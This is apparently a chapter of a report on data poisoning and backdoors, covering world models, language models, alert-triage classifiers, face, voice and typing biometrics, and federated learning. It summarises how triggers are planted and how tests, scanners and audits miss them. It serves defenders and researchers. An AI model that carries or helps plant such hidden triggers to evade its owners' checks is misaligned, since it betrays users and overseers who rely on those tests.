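The same problem arises with models that help to steer machines, although accuracy isn't the usual measure for them. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose what to do. The attacker supplies a poisoned world model, and the buyer trains or runs the controller on clean data. When the trigger appears in the camera image, the controller chooses the action the attacker wanted.

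In a simulated walking task, controllers built on the poisoned model scored an average of 961 without the trigger, compared with 958 for controllers built on a clean model. With the trigger, the poisoned model's controllers averaged only 42.

Riaño and colleagues then asked whether a buyer could recognise a poisoned world model with ordinary checks. They measured how well four poisoned and seven clean models reconstructed images and predicted the next step, and how internally consistent the models were. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal variation of clean models on every measure, while the fourth was a clear outlier.

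Four models are too few to say how often such checks would fail. The 95% confidence interval for the share of models that pass runs from about 19% to 99%. The poisoned models' typical errors were slightly larger than the clean models' on every measure, but the difference was too small to identify an individual model as poisoned.

Poisoning was easier to notice in some tasks. For a four-legged walker, it cut the average score without the trigger by about a quarter, from 697 to 519. Someone who could compare the model with a clean one would see that something was wrong, but a buyer who has only the poisoned model might conclude that the task is hard.

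### Does a passed accuracy test show fitness for use?

Relying on an accuracy test is reasonable because a model that gets enough test cases right to meet its task requirement will probably do well in service too, provided the test cases resemble the work it will do. This reasoning is sound for a program that sorts holiday photographs, since its mistakes are all about equally serious and nobody chooses the photographs to fool it.

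Neither condition holds for alert triage, where an intruder who knows about the blind spot will use Alice's account for every attack.

An attacker who has poisoned a model already knows where its blind spot is, because creating it was the purpose of the attack. Clean models have blind spots too, and nobody rejects accuracy tests for that reason, but an attacker has to find them, usually by trying inputs and risking an alarm.

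Adding more general tests doesn't help if they all leave out the same inputs. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones to make 12 language models insert a chosen word, such as the name of a country, whenever they performed one task, such as writing a poem. In the most vulnerable set-up for each model, 11 of the 12 inserted the word in more than 70% of their responses to that task, though the average success rate across all set-ups was 39%. The models' scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one point on average and never by more than 3.4 points. These benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, so they never ask for a poem. An unwanted country in a poem is harmless, but a buyer who looked at the benchmark scores would have had no reason to investigate.

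The stricter requirement that a model miss no real threat in its evaluation helps more. *REFINE* (2026) describes an alert-triage system whose designers maximise accuracy only under this condition. A model that classified everything as benign would fail it, but the condition covers only the attacks in the test. If a model catches all of 300 randomly chosen attacks, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, but that is again an average, and the 300 may not include an attack on Alice's account.

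### Testing users and attack types separately

Calculating the miss rate for each user and each kind of attack makes a total failure easy to see, even with very few cases. For example, a clean detector that misses 20% of attacks at random will miss five out of five only about once in 3,000 times.

With many groups, some will look bad by chance. A poor detector has more of these, so a blind spot in it is much easier to hide. Suppose the owner has five malicious alerts for each of 1,000 users. At a miss rate of 20%, fewer than one user should have all five missed by chance. At the clean Qwen3 model's miss rate of 71%, about 180 users would, and Alice would not stand out among them.

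Most organisations don't have five malicious alerts per user, and most of their users have probably never been attacked. But the owner can take ten known malicious alerts and replay each under every user's name. If the verdict changes when only the name changes, the model is using the name. For 1,000 users, this takes 10,000 classifications. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that its triage models cost $0.0008 to $0.009 per call, so the whole test would cost $8 to $90.

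Replaying alerts with the username changed would reveal a model that dismisses everything from Alice. It would also have settled whether the poisoned models in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment classified her alerts differently from anyone else's. A changed classification doesn't prove poisoning, though, because there may be good reason to classify an administrator's alerts differently from a receptionist's.

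The test can't find a blind spot that depends on something the owner didn't vary. Suppose an alert has 20 fields with 50 possible values each. There are 1,000 single values to try, but 475,000 pairs and more than 142 million combinations of three. An exhaustive search therefore isn't feasible for a trigger made of several ordinary values. The test also can't find blind spots for kinds of attack that aren't in the owner's collection.

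### Comparing with a clean model

An owner can judge a model better by comparing it with a clean reference model than by using a fixed pass mark. That comparison would have exposed the poisoned Llama model's 13-point loss and the four-legged walker's poor performance.

Comparing two models' individual decisions is a more sensitive test for poisoning than comparing their accuracy scores. Suppose a clean model and a suspect model disagree on 30 of 1,000 test alerts, including all five that Alice sent. By chance, only about 0.15 of the disagreements should involve her alerts. Yet the models' accuracy might differ by less than a percentage point, or not at all if the suspect model does better on other alerts.

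This works only if the test contains some of Alice's alerts. On inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model and a clean one may agree almost perfectly. Riaño and colleagues found that a poisoned model's predictions over several steps drifted slightly further from reality, but they needed a matched clean model to distinguish this drift from ordinary variation between training runs. Even then, the drift didn't reveal what the trigger would do.

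A clean reference is also hard to get, because the owner needs either trusted training data or a version of the model from before the poisoning. Someone who buys a finished model often cannot access its training data, but may be able to download the base model the seller started from.

### Audits for poisoned tasks and triggers

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses the base model in this way to look for poisoned tasks like the poem-writing one. The audit starts with a list of 141 tasks. It gives both models the same text, compares the probabilities they assign to the next word, and selects the three tasks on which the models differ most. For those three, it searches the tuned model's responses for words or phrases that recur but never appear in the base model's.

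The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of a Llama model, but many of these attacks had worked badly. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses, it identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

The audit's results depend on which tasks are on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean and identified the wrong task for the other eight. Ordinary tuning can also hide the poisoned task by changing the model's behaviour on many others. In a smaller test, the audit identified the right task for 8 of 12 models tuned on 20 harmless tasks, but for at most 2 of 12 tuned on 40 or 100. Checking all 141 tasks instead of three does not solve the problem, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

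This audit would probably miss a poisoned alert classifier, because it checks the responses for new words and the poisoned classifier answers "benign", a word the clean model also uses all the time.

Other audits look for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It then tests which fragments change the model's behaviour as a trigger would. The scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

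How much a model leaks seems to vary widely. When Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on a publicly released backdoored model, the trigger appeared in 288 of 510 generated texts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 short texts sampled from a model with a different backdoor was related to that backdoor. This test used only free sampling from the model, not Microsoft's full procedure. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the full scanner detected two of four models with a trigger and none of 18 with a poisoned task, which have no trigger to find.

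Passing a backdoor scan is weak evidence that a model is clean, and a model can fail one without having been sabotaged. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these accidental triggers just like planted ones, so the owner has reason to fix both. But Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

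Some blind spots will get past all of these tests, so the owner can also restrict what the model may decide alone. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested a rule that lets a triage model close an alert only if its confidence is high and the risk isn't too high. The model had wrongly closed every alert for 17 attacks. The rule kept at least one alert open for 6 of them, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. That model wasn't poisoned. A poisoned one may well have high confidence when it dismisses Alice's alerts, because its training data labelled them benign.

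A safer check is to have staff re-examine a random 1% of the alerts the model dismisses, regardless of how confident the model was. If an intruder using Alice's account sets off ten alerts a day and the model dismisses them all, staff have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one on the first day and about an even chance within a week.

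## When a poisoned authentication system admits the wrong person

In the alert-triage example, the intruder was already using Alice's account. Poisoning can also let an intruder in, if the system that checks identities was trained on corrupted data.

### From a face to a decision

A biometric system recognises people by a trait such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of typing. The user first enrols by presenting the trait to a sensor, often several times. In face recognition, a neural network turns each picture into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The system stores these lists, or their average, as the user's record, called a template.

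At each login, the system makes a new list and calculates a match score, which is higher the closer the list is to the stored record. The system treats a score above the decision threshold as a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own record that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

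Both rates describe a single comparison. In verification, the system compares the user only with the record of the person they claim to be. In identification, it compares the user with every enrolled person's record. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who claims to be Alice has a 0.01% chance of matching her record. If a door camera compares the stranger with 10,000 enrolled employees, the chance of at least one match is about 63%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

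NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, require a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups. The previous limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST only recommends a false non-match rate (FNMR) under 5%, since a rejected user can try again or log in another way. The FMR requirement covers "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. It does not account for active impersonation, which NIST gives as one reason to limit the use of biometrics.

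A wrong match in one comparison does not necessarily give the wrong person access, because the system may also require a phone or a PIN. A login check also cannot confirm who is using the system an hour later, so some systems monitor how the user types or swipes during the session to detect whether somebody else has taken over.

### One open account among ten thousand

Suppose a system has 10,000 users and a false match rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Each user could try to log in as any of the 9,999 others, which makes 99,990,000 ordered pairs of impostor and victim. Poisoning then raises one impostor's chance of matching one victim from 0.01% to 90%.

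- rise in the average FMR = (0.9 − 0.0001) ÷ 99,990,000 ≈ 0.000000009

The average false match rate (FMR) rises by nine in a billion, so it is still effectively 1 in 10,000. But this impostor has a 99.9% chance of getting into the victim's account within three independent tries.

Testing every pair once wouldn't reveal the poisoning, because it adds only 0.9 to an expected total of about 10,000 false matches, which varies by about 100 by chance. Checking each account separately is hardly better. The poisoning raises the average number of false matches between the other 9,999 users and the victim's record from one to 1.9, but about a quarter of clean accounts would show two or more by chance.

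The owner would find the failure by testing each pair ten times with fresh pictures. The poisoned pair would match about nine times out of ten. A clean pair should almost never match that often unless the two people look very alike. This takes a billion comparisons, but a computer can do them easily because each one only compares two lists of numbers.

The test works only if the impostor is an enrolled user and the owner has everyone's records in one place. Phones keep the record in protected hardware, and NIST recommends comparing on the user's device because a central system is more open to large-scale attacks. That advice is sensible, but nobody can run the test when the records stay on separate devices.

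A backdoor that lets one impostor match every user would be easier to notice. If the impostor had a 90% chance of matching each of the other 9,999 accounts, the average FMR would rise to about 1.9 in 10,000, and the system would fail NIST's requirement. But if the trigger is a particular pair of glasses, the measured FMR doesn't change unless somebody in the test wears them.

### Records that learn from each login

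People's faces change as they age or grow beards, so many systems add newly accepted samples to the user's record. An impostor can exploit this to shift the record step by step, much as an attacker shifts what an anomaly detector classifies as normal.

In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. They took 60 webcam pictures of each of 40 people and stored the average of ten as each person's record. They then simulated an attack by every person on every other, 1,560 pairs in all. In each simulation, the attacker submits a series of fake faces, which could be printed on paper, each a little closer to the attacker's own.

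In one version of the system, old samples lost influence as new ones arrived. An impostor's chance of acceptance with their own face was about 1% at the start. It rose to between 10% and 20% after five fake faces, and approached 50% for most victims after ten. When the record kept all past samples at equal weight, the attack needed many more fake faces. In both versions, enrolling five pictures instead of ten halved the number needed.

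The system had a stricter threshold for updating a user's record than for accepting a login. The update threshold was so strict that most users' records never changed even when nobody was attacking. This removed most of the benefit of updating and still didn't prevent the attack.

These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the system and the victim's record perfectly. The victim also never logged in during the attack. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) reported that the attack also worked with several stored samples per user, with other matching methods, and when the attacker knew less.

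*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) extends the attack to modern face recognition. The attacker, who has one photograph of the victim but doesn't know the stored record, stands in front of the camera wearing coloured glasses. These are designed to make the system register a face between the attacker's and the victim's. The attacker changes the glasses as the record shifts towards their own face, and eventually gets in without them.

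The experiment used pictures of 500 people, 100 to set thresholds and 400 as attackers and victims, and tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs. Each record began with ten pictures. An attack counted as successful when the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range over three neural networks, with old and new samples counting equally.

| How the system compares a new face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
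|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the record | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest picture in the record | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary learned from the record | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Comparing with the closest picture is the most vulnerable method, because a single bad picture lets in everything near it. Averaging dilutes the bad picture with ten good ones. Giving recent pictures more weight removes much of this protection, and the attacker's success rate against averaging after three attempts rises to between 55% and 86%.

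The victim would probably notice nothing. The system kept accepting the victim almost as often as before and rejecting almost everyone else.

An attacker who doesn't have the system's neural network can design the glasses using a different one. The success rate after ten attempts then drops to between 5% and 30%, because for most pairs the system never accepts any of the glasses. These figures may be too high, since the attacker still used the target system to learn which glasses it was likely to accept.

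The experiment probably overstates today's danger in two other ways. Lovisotto and colleagues drew the glasses onto photographs and didn't test them on a real camera. They also set the thresholds where the two error rates were equal, at 0.9% to 3.0%, so the system's FMR was at least 90 times NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000. A stricter threshold accepts only faces closer to the record, so each step of the attack has to be smaller. The earlier attack was also tested at too high a rate, about 1%. Neither experiment shows how many attempts an attacker would need at NIST's limit.

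In these attacks, every sample the system accepts is already a false match. The 2019 experiment used the same threshold for updating the record as for logging in, so an attacker whose glasses can change the record can also log in with them. Poisoning also gives the attacker lasting access without a disguise, which matters most to someone who wants to return often, such as a jealous partner or a dishonest colleague.

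### Models trained on false faces

The other way in is through the neural network itself. Here the attacker corrupts the pictures from which it learns, before anyone enrols.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a network to identify 1,283 people from about 600,000 pictures. They added five pictures based on one person's face and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified the first person as the second every time. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network.

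To let anyone pass as the target, the attackers put the same sunglasses on 57 pictures of various people and labeled each one with the target's name. The system then accepted about 90% of pictures with those sunglasses as the target, while other glasses had no effect. An owner who tested the system with a few other pairs would therefore conclude that it was working properly.

The choice of glasses mattered a good deal. When the glasses were faded to make the training pictures less conspicuous, an attack using 57 pictures with large black frames succeeded only 7% of the time. With 577 pictures, every pattern tested succeeded more than 90% of the time.

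The 57 poisoned pictures were less than 0.01% of the whole collection, but if the target had an average number of pictures, about 470, they made up about a tenth of those under the target's name. Someone who checked each person's pictures separately would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong faces.

This network could recognise only people in its training data. A phone's network usually learns from other people's faces before the owner buys the phone, so a poisoner can't attach the owner's name to a false picture. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor that avoids this problem by making the network accept the attacker as anyone. It also notes that most backdoor attacks on face recognition assume some control over the model.

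Whether such control is realistic depends on the attacker. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls manipulation of the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know nothing about the system. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider who needs to know nothing about the network, such as a member of the team that collects pictures for a company's door system. Both views are plausible, since a stranger can do little, but an employee or a supplier of training data could add 57 pictures easily enough.

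The 2024 paper proposes an easier attack for outsiders, in which they enrol a crafted face that the system will later match with more than one person. This corrupts one record without changing the network. The attack would be much harder if a clerk took the enrolment picture on the spot than if applicants submitted their own through an online form.

More recent work has focused on voice authentication. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports a backdoor that succeeded 99.94% of the time after 1% of the training data was poisoned. Another backdoor, aimed at speaker verification, hardly changed the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. *GDBack* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter a small part of the training speech but has no access to the model,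 as could happen when a company trains on public recordings.

Verification is harder to attack than identification for voices too. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) says some attacks on voice verification need up to 25 triggers, because the attacker doesn't know which one will resemble the victim, and calls that many login attempts unrealistic under typical limits. NIST's limits would allow that many, though. A biometric system without a liveness check may allow five failures in a row, and then must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, up to a total of 50. An attacker could make all 25 attempts in little more than ten minutes. NIST does rule out voice comparison, so this matters only to services that don't follow its guidelines.

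An owner who suspects a backdoor can search for its trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that suggests accessories likely to be the trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among its first five suggestions 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute-force search.

### Behaviour during a session

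Behavioural monitoring has much higher error rates than face recognition. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) describes a system that checks how users type their password and then how they type during the session. The password check has an equal error rate of 3.77%. At a threshold that accepts 5% of impostor samples, the session check accepts the rightful user 83.53% of the time. If the session check flags the typing as suspicious, the system sends the user back to the password check.

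*GANTouch* (2022) argues that error rates around 10% can be good enough for this purpose, because an impostor has to pass many checks in one session. An impostor with a 5% chance of passing each check would pass five independent checks about three times in ten million. The rightful user would pass all five only about 41% of the time, so a failed check should prompt another login rather than lock the account.

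If poisoning teaches the session monitor to treat the impostor's typing as the user's, the impostor also passes five checks 41% of the time, and the monitor interrupts the impostor no more often than the account's owner. Repeating the check no longer makes up for a weak comparison, because every check uses the same poisoned profile. The password check could still stop the impostor, but it also adapts to changes in typing, so both checks may fail if the impostor can influence both sets of samples.

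Behavioural profiles probably need more frequent updates than records of faces. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that injury, stress or new habits can change how people behave, and that accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the learned profile. *Frictionless Authentication Systems* (2018) warned that retraining profiles by discarding old data gives an impostor a chance to attack. Researchers had already carried out such attacks on typing profiles. Companies now use behavioural monitoring to detect fraud and to check the identity of students during online exams, but the published error rates of current monitors come mostly from tests without poisoning.

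An exam is a difficult case because the rightful user may be the attacker. A student who wants a friend to sit the final exam could poison the typing profile without breaking into the system, by letting the friend take some of the practice sessions. The profile would then include both people's typing patterns.

### When the rightful user is locked out

As a record comes to resemble an impostor, it may also resemble its owner less. In the 2012 face experiment, the system accepted victims almost as often after five fake faces as it had before the attack. After ten, it accepted most of them much less often, and the attacker was more likely to get in than the victim.

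How often a poisoned system rejects its legitimate user depends mainly on whether it discards old samples. Lovisotto and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a system that kept five pictures in each user's record and dropped old ones. More than 40% of the victim's attempts failed after five poisoned samples, and over 90% failed after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues' own system kept every sample, and its rejections of the victim barely rose.

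Some attackers want to lock out legitimate users. *LOPA* describes an attack on self-updating fingerprint records meant to make the system reject the right finger. The attack reduced the average acceptance of the targeted fingers by 42.86%.

In the 10,000-user system, locking one person out completely would raise the average FNMR from 5% to about 5.01%. This failure is as hard to see in the average as the open account, but the victim finds out at the next login. At an FNMR of 90%, a user needs ten attempts on average to get in.

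An impersonator has reason to avoid locking out the legitimate user, because a user who is repeatedly rejected will enrol again, replacing the poisoned record with a clean one.

The harm from a lockout depends on the fallback. *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic* explains that Android phones treat biometrics as a secondary method and return to a PIN, pattern or password when biometrics fail. The owner then loses a few seconds. NIST requires services to always offer a non-biometric alternative. Without an alternative, a nurse whose fingerprint no longer opens the medicine cabinet has to find a colleague, and a patient may have to wait.

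The fallback can also be a weakness. An attacker who can watch the victim type may cause a lockout to learn the PIN. NIST also describes account recovery as the weak point of many authentication systems, because organisations tend to choose cheap and less secure methods for it. A call centre that resets accounts for people whose face is no longer recognised may also reset one for an attacker who falsely claims to have that problem.

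### What stands between a wrong match and a breach

For an impostor with a 90% chance of matching, the chance of a breach in one attempt is:

- chance of a breach = 0.9 × chance of passing the liveness check × chance of having the other factors

Each of the last two terms is the chance given that the impostor has passed the steps before it.

A liveness check is meant to distinguish a real face from a photograph, mask or video. NIST requires one for face recognition and recommends that it accept less than 7% of fakes. Such a check could block the printed faces in the 2012 attack. If each of ten prints had an independent 7% chance of passing, all ten would almost never pass. However, a printing method that gets past the check once may do so again.

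After the poisoning, however, the liveness check is useless because the impostor presents a real, living face. It probably also fails to stop a person wearing the right sunglasses. NIST sets the false match rate (FMR) for zero-effort attempts like these, but the test that certified the system used clean records.

The liveness check may be a trained model too. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes poisoning such a model's training data so that a fake with a trigger passes as genuine. If the liveness check and the recognition network are trained on pictures from the same supplier, one poisoner could corrupt both.

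Attempt limits work well against ordinary impostors. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, ten independent tries have about a 0.1% chance of success, and 100 tries have about a 1% chance. But the limits don't stop someone who gets in on the first attempt nine times out of ten. During the poisoning, they help only if the system rejects the attacker's samples, because accepted samples count as successful logins and NIST recommends resetting the failure count after each one.

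A second factor is the better safeguard. NIST allows biometrics only together with something the user physically has, such as a phone or a security key. A face match alone won't admit a remote impostor who doesn't have the victim's phone.

If the face record is stored on the phone, anyone who poisons it by standing in front of the camera is holding the phone, so requiring the phone as a second factor adds no protection against the person most likely to carry out the attack. At an office door with a shared camera, requiring a badge does add protection, because the attacker can poison the record without touching the victim's badge. A PIN helps in both places, provided the attacker doesn't know it.

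The harm from a breach depends on what the account can do. An impostor accepted by a canteen's face scanner gets a meal, but one accepted by a banking app may be able to empty an account. Android sorts biometric sensors into three classes, based partly on how often they accept impostors and fakes, and gives each class different privileges. Because the class is assigned to the sensor, a phone with a poisoned biometric record keeps all the privileges granted for its sensor's performance on clean records. A bank can limit the damage by requiring separate approval for large payments.

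A breach also lasts until somebody removes its cause. Changing the password doesn't fix a poisoned face record. Enrolling the victim again does, but it doesn't fix a backdoored network. Retraining the network on clean data removes the backdoor, but the retrained network's output can't be compared with the old face records. Every user then has to enrol again, or the owner has to recompute the records from stored pictures. With 10,000 users, that could take weeks.

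### Defences that watch updates

An impostor's samples all have to move the record toward the same face, so they should lie in roughly the same direction from the record's centre, while genuine changes are more varied. Lovisotto and colleagues used this idea to build a check that compares the directions of consecutive updates and removes samples that are too closely aligned. It detected more than 99% of attacks by the time the second poisoned sample was submitted, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's own pictures.

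They also tested the check on more than 1.1 million genuine updates. The table gives its EER, the error rate at the setting where the share of poisoned updates it misses equals the share of genuine updates it wrongly flags.

| Genuine change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
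| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses cause the most trouble because they change every picture in much the same way, as an impostor does. People who start wearing glasses are also among those who most need their records updated.

A rate of 7.7% is far too high for alarms that a person has to examine. If 10,000 users each produce 100 updates a year, the check wrongly flags about 77,000 of them. If an attacker submits ten samples against one user, the check catches about nine, so there are more than 8,000 false alarms for every real one. The check makes sense only if the system discards flagged updates automatically. Each mistake then does little harm, since the user is still logged in and only the update to their record is lost, but over the years some people will be rejected more and more often.

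Each test sequence contained only poisoned or only genuine updates. In ordinary use, the victim's logins would fall between the attacker's, so poisoned samples might not be consecutive and the check could miss the direction they share. Storing more than the last update would probably help.

Another defence restores the old record if several updates in a row move it too far too quickly, but a new beard can trigger it too. Kloft and Laskov's rule, which stops learning when a detector rejects too many ordinary events, is of little use here. The 2019 attack barely increased rejections of the victim, and a phone has no separate set of the owner's pictures for measuring them.

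Asking for a PIN before each update is simpler and probably more effective. Windows Hello worked this way when Lovisotto and colleagues described it. By their account, Apple's Face ID updated the record after accepting a face of sufficient quality, or when the user entered the right passcode soon after a rejection. Requiring a PIN adds a few seconds to each update and keeps out anyone who doesn't know it, but it doesn't stop a family member who does.

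The system can also keep the original enrolment pictures and add a new sample only if it matches them, rather than the updated record. The record can then contain only faces within one threshold distance of the original, so even a system that compares a new face with the closest stored picture accepts nothing more than two threshold distances from the original. Without this rule, the attacker can keep moving the record further away. However, a user's face eventually ages out of the permitted range, and the user then has to enrol again, preferably in front of somebody who checks an identity card.

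## How far laboratory results predict failures in the field

Most poisoning experiments start with corrupted records already in the training data and measure only how much poison it takes to corrupt the model's answers. To cause the same damage in a deployed system, an attacker has to reach the training data, supply enough poison, get it past any filtering, and cause an error that no safeguard stops. The chance of harm is the product of the chances of success at these four steps, each given success at the earlier ones. If each chance were 50%, one attempt in 16 would cause harm.

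### Reaching the data

An attacker's access to training data depends mostly on where the data come from. Language models learn from public web pages, which anybody can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training such models.

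*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and concluded that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an impractically large share of training data. It found that the practitioners' organisations often restrict access to that data. Such restrictions would make it much harder for a stranger to reach a water plant's sensor archive, for example, but an insider may already have the access they need.

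Companies also clean their data before training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that this makes a commercial chatbot considerably harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph. The article adds that models used by hospitals and banks often rely on narrower data and fewer checks. If that is right, these models may be the easiest to poison for an attacker who gains access, even though they are the hardest to reach.

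### Two hundred and fifty documents

The amount of poison needed used to look like a serious obstacle to attacks on large models, because researchers measured it as a share of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training text or on their number. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models received more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also tested with half and twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained three models for each combination,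 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack counted as a success if the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of its unpredictability, was more than 50 points higher with the trigger than without it.

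With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size", which goes beyond what the experiment tested.

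These results do not show that a security detector would fail. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could get access to the data or get past filtering. An operator would also notice gibberish output immediately, while the dangerous failure in a detector is a plausible but wrong verdict of "benign". The attacker would still have to get the trigger into the detector's input.

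Developers normally train a language model further before releasing it, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic further training. They also planted a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, and its success rate slowly fell as they continued training on clean text. They say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

Whether a fixed number of records is enough to poison a detector also depends on how the detector learns. It can be enough if the detector compares nearest neighbours, but not if it averages a growing archive.

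Souly and colleagues also tuned an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. This task is closer to alert triage because the model chooses between obeying and refusing, much as a triage model calls an alert benign or malicious. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger worked. More clean alerts therefore may not dilute the poison when a team tunes a language model on its own alerts, although the triage experiment involving Alice's account used only synthetic data.

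### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, many devices each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word. An attacker can easily take part with one phone, so the main question is how many phones a poisoning attack needs.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier research assumed attackers could compromise far too many devices. Some attacks required 25% of devices, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The paper puts the realistic upper limit at 0.1% of devices for poisoning the data on them, and at 0.01% for model poisoning, where the attacker breaks into a device and alters the model updates it sends.

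The table gives the shared model's accuracy at those limits when the server takes a plain average.

| Test data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowers accuracy by at most two points, but model poisoning lowers it by up to ten when one device in 10,000 is hostile. Simple defences, such as shrinking any unusually large change before averaging, largely remove both effects. With robust averaging methods, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings even when 1% of devices were hostile. Limiting how much data each device contributes also worked well against data poisoning.

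That protection helps only where somebody has installed it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, 11 of which offer no specific protection against poisoning.

The 0.1% limit is also a judgement about cost, drawn from surveys and discussions with experts. It amounts to a million phones for Gboard but only ten for a service with 10,000 users, so an attacker who can't afford that share of Gboard's phones may be able to afford it on the smaller service.

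Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which have to spoil the model's answers to all kinds of inputs while training on honest devices' data keeps correcting them. That data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to correct a backdoor's effect. The study's results therefore don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues.

Later work has tested the argument. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports that security detectors lost negligible accuracy when up to 5% of participants had poisoned data. Even 40% did little damage if each corrupted only a quarter of its records. This test is the closest of these to the systems discussed here, but a detector that loses little accuracy could still miss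 one kind of attack.

Chen and colleagues re-ran more than a dozen attacks on image, text and tabular data in a simulation of 100 devices with uneven data and unreliable connections. The server picked 10 devices at random in each round, and the attacker controlled at most 10% of all devices. Many attacks became unstable or worked on only some data sets, and several lost their effect or noticeably worsened the model's performance on its normal task. The researchers concluded that idealised tests often overstate the risk.

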